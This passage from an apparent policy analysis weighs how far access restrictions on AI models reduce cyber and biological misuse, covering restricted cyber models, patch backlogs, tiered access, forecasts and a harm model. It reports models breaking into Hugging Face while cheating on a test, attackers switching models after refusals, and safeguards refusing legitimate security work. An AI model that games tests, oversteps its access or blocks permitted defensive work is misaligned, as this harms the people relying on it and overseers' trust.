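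A ban can make reporting less informative. If plotters know a shop will refuse them, they may go straight to an illegal seller who won't report them. Requiring sellers to report purchases of unrestricted chemicals reduces this problem, because buyers have less reason to avoid ordinary shops.

### Chemicals run out, but a downloaded model doesn't

The 1995 shock worked against people who were already making methamphetamine because they had used up their chemicals and needed more. An AI model doesn't run out, so people who had already downloaded an open-weight model could keep using it after it was withdrawn.

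Hosted models are more like precursor chemicals than downloadable models are, because users have to return to the provider for every request, giving it another chance to notice a plot. If each purchase or request had an independent 5% chance of revealing the plot, 20 of them would reveal it 64% of the time. Downloading a model is a single, usually unremarkable event.

A handful of developers make the best open-weight models, just as a few companies supplied much of the methamphetamine trade in 1995. But stopping those developers from releasing new models would only hold back the next improvement. Attackers would keep the capabilities they already have, so there would be no sudden drop like the fall in methamphetamine purity after the seizures.

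The shift from domestic drugs to imports also only partly resembles what might happen with AI. Methamphetamine users can buy the drug instead of making it. Similarly, a criminal who can't get a model to write hacking software may be able to buy or download some that already exists. Controls on individual users could then shift business towards larger and more capable suppliers, as the Czech controls seem to have done. Someone who wants a biological weapon has no comparable market, so a control that stops them from making one is harder to get round.

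Drug suppliers also have more reason to recover than many attackers do, because they have customers waiting and can spread the cost of finding a new source over years of sales. A criminal group that lives on ransom payments is in a similar position. But a lone novice planning one attack may never replace a source that a drug business would replace in a few months.

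## What defenders gain and lose while access is restricted

A control that only delays attackers can still protect people who use the time to prepare. In software, preparing mostly means finding and fixing flaws before attackers discover them. Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their strongest cyber models in 2026 partly to give defenders time to do this, and what happened next gives some idea of how much the extra time helps.

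### From April to December 2026

On 7 April, Anthropic let a group of large technology and cybersecurity companies use Claude Mythos Preview to strengthen their defences (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*), but did not release the model to the public. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also released in April, scored almost as high as Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cyber index.

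By 16 April, the UK government had sent business leaders an open letter about the risk (techUK, *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, 2026). The NCSC also told organisations to prepare for a rush of urgent software updates (The Record, *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*).

Defenders vetted by OpenAI could use their version of GPT-5.5 to look for bugs and study malware, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). In Anthropic's own programme, Project Glasswing, the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity by 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

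Mozilla, one of the partners, used the restricted model, Mythos Preview, to find and fix 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser. That is over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The increase suggests how much the restricted model added for defenders, though some of it may have come from Mozilla searching harder the second time.

Public disclosures then rose sharply. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 major software organisations reported to the CVE list, a public catalogue of known flaws. The monthly record before Mythos Preview was about 490, but the count reached around 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. Epoch AI is almost certain that some of the increase happened because flaws became easier to find, but thinks greater interest in looking for them may also have contributed.

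Defenders didn't always need a restricted model. In three weeks, business customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, and that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC said AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September.

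In October, Anthropic reported that Glasswing partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The count comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. But Todd noted in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that fewer than half of the surveyed partners disclosed how many flaws they had patched.

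On 1 December, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved its hardest simulated network in every run they completed. The network has stronger security than the one Mythos Preview solved in April, and its designers did not plant a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's restricted model from June, failed every attempt. AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could get the models to do.

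The NCSC responded the same day with a warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

### Did the delay prevent attacks?

The timing fits the idea that restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders about five months. Anthropic announced the model in April, GLM-5.3 brought a similar ability to build exploits to open-weight models in August, and the rise in attacks began in September.

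But the attackers behind that rise mostly didn't need a model as capable as Mythos Preview. The NCSC found they were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and many users of the attack program ARTEX chose a cheap DeepSeek model. ARTEX came out in July, so its spread could explain the timing just as well as GLM-5.3 could.

The apparently quiet summer has several possible explanations. Victims can take weeks or months to notice an intrusion, so some attacks from July and August may have been discovered only later. Attackers may also have had enough known flaws to exploit without searching for new ones. Nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April.

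The security company VulnCheck identified 442 CVE entries for flaws that Anthropic found, and saw evidence of attacks using only two of them (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Early fixes may have kept attackers from using the others, or attackers may never have wanted to use them.

The second explanation probably covers most of them. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck confirmed attacks on 14 of 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI, about the same share as for flaws in general. At that rate, fixing 1,000 flaws would remove about 13 that attackers would have used. Even that could overstate the benefit, because an attacker who loses one flaw may exploit another.

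Researchers could learn more by comparing software that Glasswing partners scanned with similar software that nobody scanned. If attackers later found and exploited fewer new flaws in the scanned software, early access probably helped. But a fair match would be hard to find, because the partners' software is unusually important and attracts more attention from attackers.

### Why fixes lag behind discoveries

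Outsiders can follow only part of Glasswing. Anthropic scans open-source software itself and keeps a public record of some of the results, which VulnCheck has been tracking.

| | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Total findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Listed individually in the public record | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |

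By November, 0.6% of all findings had been marked as fixed. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, considers this a failure and questions Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of the findings it has checked are real.

The percentage makes the programme look worse than it is, because the people who maintain open-source projects can't fix flaws they haven't heard about. The breakdown in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) implies that maintainers had received about 5,100 of the listed reports and fixed 4% of them. Many of those reports were recent.

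The public record also excludes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products (Cornelißen, *Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic says the record probably undercounts open-source fixes too, since some maintainers repair flaws without announcing them.

Anthropic acknowledges a serious bottleneck in reviewing and patching flaws. By May it had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time. By October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws, and people had reviewed only about 6,000 of them, according to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

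The new service lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. This removes the wait for Anthropic's reviewers but gives more work to maintainers, many of them volunteers, who must spend time checking even false reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the first 34, he rejected 19 and confirmed six as minor flaws, with nine still to assess. In May, by contrast, reviewers judged 90.6% of a sample of Anthropic's more serious findings to be real. One project is too few to tell which result is more typical.

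The security specialist Bruce Schneier also doubts the programme's results. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he objects that Anthropic asks people to trust it without releasing the details. Anthropic says it is withholding them because they would help attackers until users have installed the patches. The industry usually keeps a flaw private for up to 90 days.

Suppose a model finds 1,000 real flaws a month, but people can fix only 100. During a six-month restriction, they will fix 600. Finding twice as many flaws wouldn't change that number, but doubling either the number of people or the length of the restriction would raise it to 1,200. More help for maintainers can therefore substitute for a longer restriction. AI could also speed up the repairs, though The Hacker News notes that patches written by AI can introduce new risks.

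### When a published fix helps attackers

A patch doesn't protect users until they install it. In Epoch AI's October test on Firefox, GLM-5.3 built its exploits from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users, as Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) reported in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. An attack using these exploits could have exposed files and saved passwords on a user's computer.

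The model took 12 to 48 hours to exploit each of the six releases, which came out between 17 September and 26 October, according to *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026). Mozilla closed the underlying hole on 27 October after the researchers reported it. A similar attempt on Google's Chrome browser failed after costing about $100,000, a hundred times as much as each Firefox exploit, so the Firefox result does not apply to all software.

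But the result shows that patching has limits. A patch protects the people who install it, but it can increase the danger for everyone else by showing attackers where the flaw was. The record number of patches also gave attackers a record number of these clues. Restricting Mythos Preview could not stop attackers from using them, because GLM-5.3 was capable enough to help and anyone could download it.

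Browsers usually update themselves, so Mozilla can protect most users by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. Many other systems depend on someone choosing to install an update. Moody's found that flaws attackers have exploited typically take three months to patch, Poireault's magazine reported in October.

Keeping a flaw secret until the patch is ready may not stop others from finding it first. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) describes a case in which someone with only a rough idea of what an open-source flaw concerned used AI agents to find it before the public patch came out.

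### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She argues that governments should plan around this buffer instead of trying to prevent capabilities from spreading, because the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability drops over time. As it drops, more people can build or run a model at that level, and keeping it from all of them would take increasingly intrusive controls.

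On this view, the most advanced models give defenders an early warning, and the value of restricting access depends on what defenders finish before the restriction stops mattering.

A commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, likewise treats Mythos as part of a class of capabilities that will probably spread, rather than as a single model that can be contained. The warnings also worked as Toner would hope. Within two months of Anthropic's announcement, governments had alerted businesses, and software makers had begun large searches for flaws.

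The main objection is that many organisations waste the time that access restrictions give them. In November, the NCSC warned that "tech on the cheap" had left British organisations exposed to AI that can uncover longstanding weaknesses (NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026)). It said that established practices would have stopped nearly all the autumn's attacks. Organisations had known about these practices for years, so another six months might not have made much difference to those that still hadn't adopted them.

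Neglect is only one reason defenders are slow. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, wrote on the agency's blog that attackers can hand work to AI more freely because they lose little when an attack fails. A defender works on live systems, where a faulty patch can shut down the business it was meant to protect. It is also harder to tell whether a defensive measure has worked than whether an attack has. A person therefore has to weigh each change, which takes time.

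The objection is weaker for software that many organisations share. If Microsoft repairs a flaw and the update installs itself, even a careless customer benefits. Glasswing started with the makers of widely used software partly for this reason. A buffer therefore helps most where a few skilled teams can protect many people, and least where each organisation has to replace old equipment or change its own settings.

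The next buffer can also start before defenders have made full use of the last one. Thousands of Glasswing's findings were still unfixed when models in December could solve a network that GPT-5.6 Sol could not. If defenders fall a little further behind with each generation of models, they would eventually face several generations' worth of work at once.

### Why biology needs more time

Developing a vaccine takes far longer than the two-week average for writing a patch. The UK authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, about eleven months after researchers published the virus's genome, and this was one of the fastest vaccine development efforts in history. Manufacturers then needed much longer to make enough doses for the world, whereas a software company can copy a finished update to millions of computers at almost no cost.

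Software defenders can also permanently fix a flaw before anyone exploits it. The human body has no equivalent repair, and nobody can make a vaccine in advance for every possible pathogen. Biological defences therefore have to work against many threats or start quickly after an outbreak.

Screening DNA orders is an example of the first approach. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for dangerous genetic material and, if so, whether they have a legitimate reason to want it. This protects people well only if nearly all suppliers take part, which may require new laws in many countries. Early detection requires laboratories, trained staff, regular sampling and a health system that can act on the results. Governments need years to put these in place.

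A six-month lag may be long enough to repair the most important software, but in biology it is barely long enough to fund a programme. This strengthens the case for longer-lasting controls on biological help, such as removing dangerous material from training data. Laboratory work is difficult, which also gives defenders some extra time, but nobody knows how much, and it may be little against trained attackers.

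### What safeguards cost defenders

Defenders often ask a model for the same help that attackers do. For example, a defender may need to know whether an exploit for a flaw would work to check whether the flaw is dangerous. Filters that judge a request without knowing who sent it can therefore block both defenders and attackers.

Anthropic's answer is its Cyber Verification Program, a trusted access scheme. In October, it merged the program with Glasswing and divided it into three levels. The table gives Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of offensive cyber operations. The conditions for applying come from Todd.

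| Level | Who can apply | Usual review time | Tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special access | Nobody needs to apply | None | All |
| Defense Access | Infrastructure operators, small security firms, open-source maintainers and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws | A few days | 46 of 50 |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | A few weeks | 0 of 50 |

With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 of the 50 tasks, the same number as without safeguards. The third level, Specialized Access, is for organisations that test systems such as power grids. Anthropic and the US government review applicants together.

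These figures show that the levels differ, but not how often the safeguards obstruct legitimate defensive work. Blocking 46 offensive tasks may be what Defense Access should do. Measuring the obstruction would require giving the model ordinary defensive requests, such as analysing malicious software after an attack, and counting how many it refused at each level.

Anthropic reports that Fable 5's filters intervene in fewer than 5% of all sessions, but this figure doesn't show how often they interrupt legitimate security work. If such work made up one session in 50, the filters could interrupt every one of those sessions and add only two percentage points to the total.

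There are signs that access restrictions hinder defenders. Dianne Penn, who manages Anthropic's research products, told Axios in June that the company was being deliberately conservative and that Fable 5 would refuse some legitimate security work. The safety non-profit SaferAI could not finish a cyber test of Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. So strict safeguards can also stop outside researchers from measuring how dangerous a model would be without those safeguards.

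Verification can solve the problem quickly. A security researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) describes being blocked in the morning and approved the same afternoon. But the researcher was an early applicant, and even a few days is too long to wait when responding to an intrusion. Organisations that might need reduced safeguards in an emergency would have to apply beforehand.

### Unequal access to the strongest models

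Anthropic's first partners could use Mythos Preview in April. Others spent the next two months lobbying for it, and in early June Anthropic widened access to more than 200 companies and governments. Axios described Anthropic and OpenAI as a new centre of power in cybersecurity because they help decide which defenders get the best tools. For security companies, early access can be a commercial advantage as well as a defensive one.

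Small organisations waited longer for access. In October, regional hospitals, town utilities and individual researchers could apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos models. By then, GLM-5.3 had been available to everyone, including attackers, for about two months. These defenders could still use publicly available models, and they benefited from fixes that larger companies had made to shared software. But no large company was going to search a hospital's custom software for flaws.

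Defenders without special access can use an open-weight model instead. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face used one such open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself. Customer access controls could not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI was running the test itself.

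Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, responded by calling for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). He argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this overstates the benefit, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

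How much an open-weight model helps defenders depends largely on their staff and equipment. Hugging Face has AI specialists and the equipment to run large models, so it could use GLM-5.2 during an attack. Few hospitals could do the same. When a capable open-weight model is released, attackers can use it before most hospitals have a practical way to do so. It is also unclear how much GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face in July, because there is no comparison with what the company could have done using a hosted model.

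The developers reply that they are widening access as their safeguards improve. In May, Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview publicly. Fable 5 followed in June. In August, Anthropic announced $35 million in usage credits for people securing open-source software and critical infrastructure, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). OpenAI argues that capable models can help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do and repair them at machine speed.

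Credits and wider access mainly help defenders find more flaws. They do less for a hospital that can't interrupt its work to install an update, or for a maintainer who already has more reports than they can read.

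## Estimating the protection for different kinds of attacker

Nobody has measured how much harm access controls prevent. Some researchers have asked experts to forecast it, and others have built models of AI misuse that a developer could adapt to estimate it. The evidence on switching, delay and lag also allows a rough calculation for each kind of attacker.

### Forecasts for biology

The largest survey of expert views on AI and biological weapons is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting geopolitical events) to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first with no special assumptions and then under various assumptions about AI.

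| Assumption | Median expert's forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

In the last two rows, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the risk, and the two measures together remove 0.85 points, or about 89% of that increase. The figures are medians of answers to separate questions, so the 89% reduction may not match what any one expert expected.

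OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025, though most participants hadn't expected any model to do so until after 2030. Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the median forecast was again 0.3%, not 1.5%. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the later survey had different participants and also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, a forecast made under an assumption seems a poor guide to what experts will think once the assumption comes true.

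Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to predict the results of Active Site's laboratory trial. The median forecaster expected 27% of novices with models to complete the core tasks, but only about 5% did. Among the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, the median forecast of an outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a repeat of the trial found that models raised success from 5% to 25%, the median forecast would rise to 0.7%.

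The forecasts varied widely around these medians. In the first round, a quarter of forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. The definition of a human-caused outbreak also included laboratory accidents, which controls on would-be attackers do little to prevent.

### Why access controls can't take all the credit

The 2025 survey covered safeguards on models and screening of DNA orders as a package, and the published summary gives no separate figure for either. The package cuts the forecast risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, which leaves 32% of it. If screening alone cut the risk by 60% and model safeguards cut the remainder by 20%, the result would be 32%. Swapping the two percentages gives the same result. The forecast is therefore compatible with access controls accounting for most of the reduction or very little of it.

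The model safeguards also combined several measures, including protection against jailbreaks and a requirement that the weights of the most capable models be kept private. No provider can impose that requirement on its rivals.

Neither half of the package is fully in place. Anyone can download GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. Harvard's Belfer Center recommends that the US require screening of all DNA orders above a certain length, including private-sector orders, which suggests current rules leave gaps. The 0.4% forecast applies to a world with much stronger protection than today's.

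### How much risk there is to remove

Another approach is to estimate the risk that AI adds, which is the most that access controls could remove. Righetti (2025) did this in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The model covers only epidemics that individuals or very small groups deliberately cause. It multiplies estimates of how many people could carry out such an attack, how many would try, how often they would succeed and how many people would die.

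Righetti puts the risk at 0.15% a year without advanced AI help, and at about 1% if AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to do the laboratory work and also helps them plan. The estimate assumes no safeguards. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates were 0.1% and 0.6%. Righetti's 90% range for the higher figure runs from 0.15% to 13%, which is much wider than the difference between Righetti's estimates and the reviewers'.

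In this model, a control reduces risk more if it deters people as well as making them less capable. Because the estimates are multiplied, halving the number of people who could carry out an attack halves the risk, and also halving the share who would try cuts it by three-quarters in total. Righetti names several safeguards that could help, including filters and data removal, but doesn't estimate how much risk each would remove.

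### A quantitative model of cyber misuse

For cyberattacks, the most detailed published work is from the non-profit SaferAI. Its paper *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* contains nine risk models, covering attackers from amateurs to the most capable states. For each model, specialists or their substitutes estimate how scores on two hacking tests translate into more attackers, more attempts, a higher chance of success or greater damage.

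SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on one risk model, which covers ransomware attacks by crime syndicates on small and medium-sized businesses. For each quantity, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasoning in a workshop and revised their answers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends this four-part question because it reduces overconfidence.

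An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has reason to report a wide range, but some of the nine experts barely did so. One apparently didn't notice the figure for attackers without AI and gave a value that was a third of it.

Each model requires about 50 estimates from every expert, so SaferAI couldn't repeat the process for all nine. For the other eight, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the part of five specialists, and one human specialist checked its answers. On the ransomware model, for which both Claude and the human experts gave estimates, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the experts' could imply an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as Claude's.

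The estimates for novices and states therefore rest on simulated experts. With the AI available in late 2025, the expected damage rose in seven of the nine models and fell in two, including one on state espionage. SaferAI thinks the expected damage fell partly because Claude gave narrower ranges than the original ones. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. The apparent fall in damage from espionage is therefore weak evidence that AI hinders states. SaferAI advises against using its exact figures to make decisions.

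All nine models assume that attackers can use AI without restriction. SaferAI suggests that later versions could multiply the harm by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* partly does this by making expected harm depend on how a developer releases a model as well as on what the model can do. But a single probability of access is not enough. Blocking 60% of attackers from a hosted model would reduce harm by 60% only if every blocked attacker gave up.

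### A calculation for three kinds of attacker

The following calculation, which allows for switching, estimates what proportion of the expected harm from each group the controls prevent in the year after developers launch a new generation of hosted models. The comparison is with a year in which anyone could use those models freely. The calculation assumes that all the leading providers have similar controls, so people who switch have to use an open-weight model. The lag figures come from cyber tests, so the results apply best to cyberattacks.

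Some attackers give up. The rest lose some time, during which they do no harm. Those who then switch to an open-weight model do less harm than they would have done with the hosted model, until open-weight models catch up. Those who get around the controls and stay on the hosted model are only delayed.

| Input | Novice | Skilled criminal | Sophisticated attacker | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who give up (g) | 10–60% | 1–10% | 0–2% | Assumed |
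| Share of the rest who switch (s) | 50–90% | 50–90% | 20–80% | Assumed |
| Loss of capability on switching (c) | 20–80% | 10–40% | 0–20% | Evidence for the 40%; the rest assumed |
| Delay in months (d) | 0.5–3 | 0–1 | 0–0.5 | Cases for the two zeros; the rest assumed |
| Lag in months (L) | 4 or 7 | 4 or 7 | 4 or 7 | Evidence from cyber tests |

The gun studies suggest that some people give up when they have to wait, but we can't derive a percentage for AI from them, so the range for novices is very wide. The ranges for the other two groups are low because drug suppliers and well-equipped hackers have usually found another way when blocked.

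The 40% comes from the speed at which models improve. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, an open-weight model four months behind the leading hosted model can complete tasks about 55% as long, and one seven months behind can complete tasks about 36% as long. The gap closes as open-weight models approach the hosted model's level, so switchers lose an average of about 24% of task length over a four-month lag and 38% over a seven-month one.

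This estimate assumes that harm falls by the same proportion as task length. Many attacks need only short tasks, so the real reduction in harm could be much smaller. It could also be larger, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded AISI's trend.

The zero delays are based on cases such as the ARTEX operator, who moved to Chinese models after getting refusals from Opus 5.5, and the state-linked group Vapor Panda, which used DeepSeek. These cases don't show that the delay was exactly zero, but they don't suggest a long one either.

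The proportion of expected harm avoided is

avoided = g + (1 − g) × [d + s × c × (L − d)] / 12

where the last part is zero if the lag is shorter than the delay. Take the high values for skilled criminals, a four-month lag and 100 units of harm. Ten units disappear because 10% of the criminals give up. The others lose one month in twelve, which removes another 7.5 units. Finally, 90% of them switch and do 40% less harm for the remaining three months of the lag, which removes 8.1 units. The total is 25.6 units, or about 26%.

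In the results, the lower figure in each range uses all the low values and the higher one uses all the high values.

| Attacker | Open-weight model already good enough | Four-month lag | Seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 14–70% | 16–72% | 19–80% |
| Skilled criminal | 1–18% | 3–26% | 4–34% |
| Sophisticated attacker | 0–6% | 0–11% | 0–15% |

These ranges follow from the chosen inputs and are not confidence intervals. It is unlikely that all the low values or all the high ones are right at once.

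The first column probably overstates the protection against novices, because it uses the same give-up rate whether or not a good substitute is available. Some people give up because they have no worthwhile alternative. If half of those people switched to a substitute instead, the top of the novices' range would fall from 70% to 48%.

Counting a single year also makes the controls look more effective, because an attack delayed until the following year counts as avoided. That is reasonable for a gang that attacks every week and loses a month's income, but not for someone who merely postpones a single planned attack. If the initial delay isn't counted as protection, the highest estimates for a four-month lag fall to 62% for novices, 18% for skilled criminals and 7% for sophisticated attackers.

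The calculation could understate the protection because it follows only one generation of hosted models. At the midpoint of every range and a lag of five and a half months, the controls prevent 16% of the harm from skilled criminals. If better hosted models kept arriving under the same controls, so that switchers stayed behind all year, that would rise to 25%.

### Which input matters most

With every input at the midpoint of its range, the reduction is 52% for novices, 16% for skilled criminals and 5% for sophisticated attackers. To show which input matters most, the table gives how many percentage points the reduction rises when one input moves from its low value to its high one and the others stay at their midpoints.

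| Input changed | Novice | Skilled criminal | Sophisticated attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who give up | 37 | 8 | 2 |
| Share of the rest who switch | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Loss of capability on switching | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| Delay | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Lag, from 4 to 7 months | 6 | 4 | 1 |

For novices, the estimate depends far more on the share who give up than on any other input. Raising that share from 10% to 60% raises the harm avoided from 33% to 70%. This input also has the weakest evidence, because misuse reports and exposed servers mostly reveal people who kept going. Better data on it would improve the estimate more than a perfect measurement of the lag would.

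For skilled criminals, the capability lost by switching models affects the estimate about as much as the share who give up. Researchers could measure this loss more easily than that share, by having the same authorised security testers use both a restricted hosted model and the best open-weight one and comparing their results. For sophisticated attackers, no single input changes the estimate much, because they have other routes whatever the true values are.

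The share of attackers who switch to a substitute matters less than one might expect, because switching reduces harm only while the substitute is less useful to them, and only in proportion to how much less useful it is.

Researchers can't easily check these results against actual damage. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* finds that the data are too incomplete to detect gradual increases caused by AI. Many victims never report attacks, and definitions of cybercrime change. A 16% reduction in the harm from one group of attackers would be just as hard to detect. Defenders also use AI, so damage could fall even if access controls did nothing.

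### When a few attackers cause most of the harm

A serious objection to this kind of estimate is that friction may least deter the attackers who cause the most harm. Suppose novices make 90% of attempts but cause only 10% of the expected harm, and sophisticated attackers account for the rest of both. Using the midpoints above, weighting every attempt equally would give a reduction of about 47%, but expected harm would fall by only about 10%.

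Righetti compares several estimates of how many people a large epidemic kills. Most of the averages are between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but leaving out events that kill more than 100 million people lowers them to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Much of the expected harm therefore comes from outcomes that are very unlikely in any given year.

SaferAI accepts that its method handles such outcomes poorly, because its experts estimated averages and people find it hard to judge the chance and size of extreme events. It suggests modelling those events separately, and notes that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm will exceed a given amount.

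But rare disasters don't by themselves change the proportion of harm that a control prevents. If an attack by a novice were as likely to become a disaster as an attack by a state, the disasters would raise both groups' expected harm by the same factor. The objection holds only if disasters also come mainly from attackers with the skill and patience to get round the controls.

That seems likely for cyberattacks. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* describes a 2026 report on catastrophic attacks on the US power grid, defined as those that black out around 100 million people for about a week. Such an attack would be roughly 10,000 times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a power grid so far. If anyone could cause such a blackout, it would probably be a well-resourced group.

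This is less clear for biology. Righetti estimates the number of people with each level of training, the share who could do the laboratory work and the share who would try in a given year. Multiplying these estimates implies that people without a doctorate in laboratory biology make up about 47% of capable attackers without advanced AI, and about 90% with it. The calculation leaves out how often the police would catch each group, and it depends on Righetti's guess that better odds would double the share of people without a doctorate who try.

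In Righetti's scenario, most of the added danger comes from people who need the most help. That makes friction more useful against the worst outcomes than the objection suggests. But the model leaves out states and large organisations, which friction is least likely to stop.

Another reply is that even a capable attacker has to succeed at many steps. In SaferAI's models, an attacker must succeed at every main stage, so small reductions in the chance of success at each stage compound, as they do in long cyber tests. If an attacker succeeds at each of ten steps 90% of the time with the best model and 85% of the time with a substitute, the chance of completing all ten falls from 35% to 20%, a relative drop of 44%.

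This argument is much weaker if the attacker can try again. With two independent attempts at every step, the chance of completing the operation is 90% with the best model and 80% with the substitute, a reduction of only 12%. Sophisticated attackers can make those extra attempts because they have more patience and money than novices. But each attempt takes time and gives defenders another chance to notice, and some steps may allow only one try.

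The protection also depends on how many steps the attacker needs AI for. If the substitute is worse at only two of the ten steps and the attacker gets one attempt at each, the chance of success falls from 35% to 31%, a relative drop of about 11%. A control on a hosted model therefore protects most when the model is the attacker's best source of help at several steps that are hard to repeat. An organisation with its own specialists at each step would lose little if it were denied the model.

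A small reduction can still be valuable if the harm is large enough. In Righetti's scenario, AI adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year, so preventing even 5% of them would save an average of 600 lives a year. But a control might not achieve even that against sophisticated attackers, for whom the low estimate above is zero.
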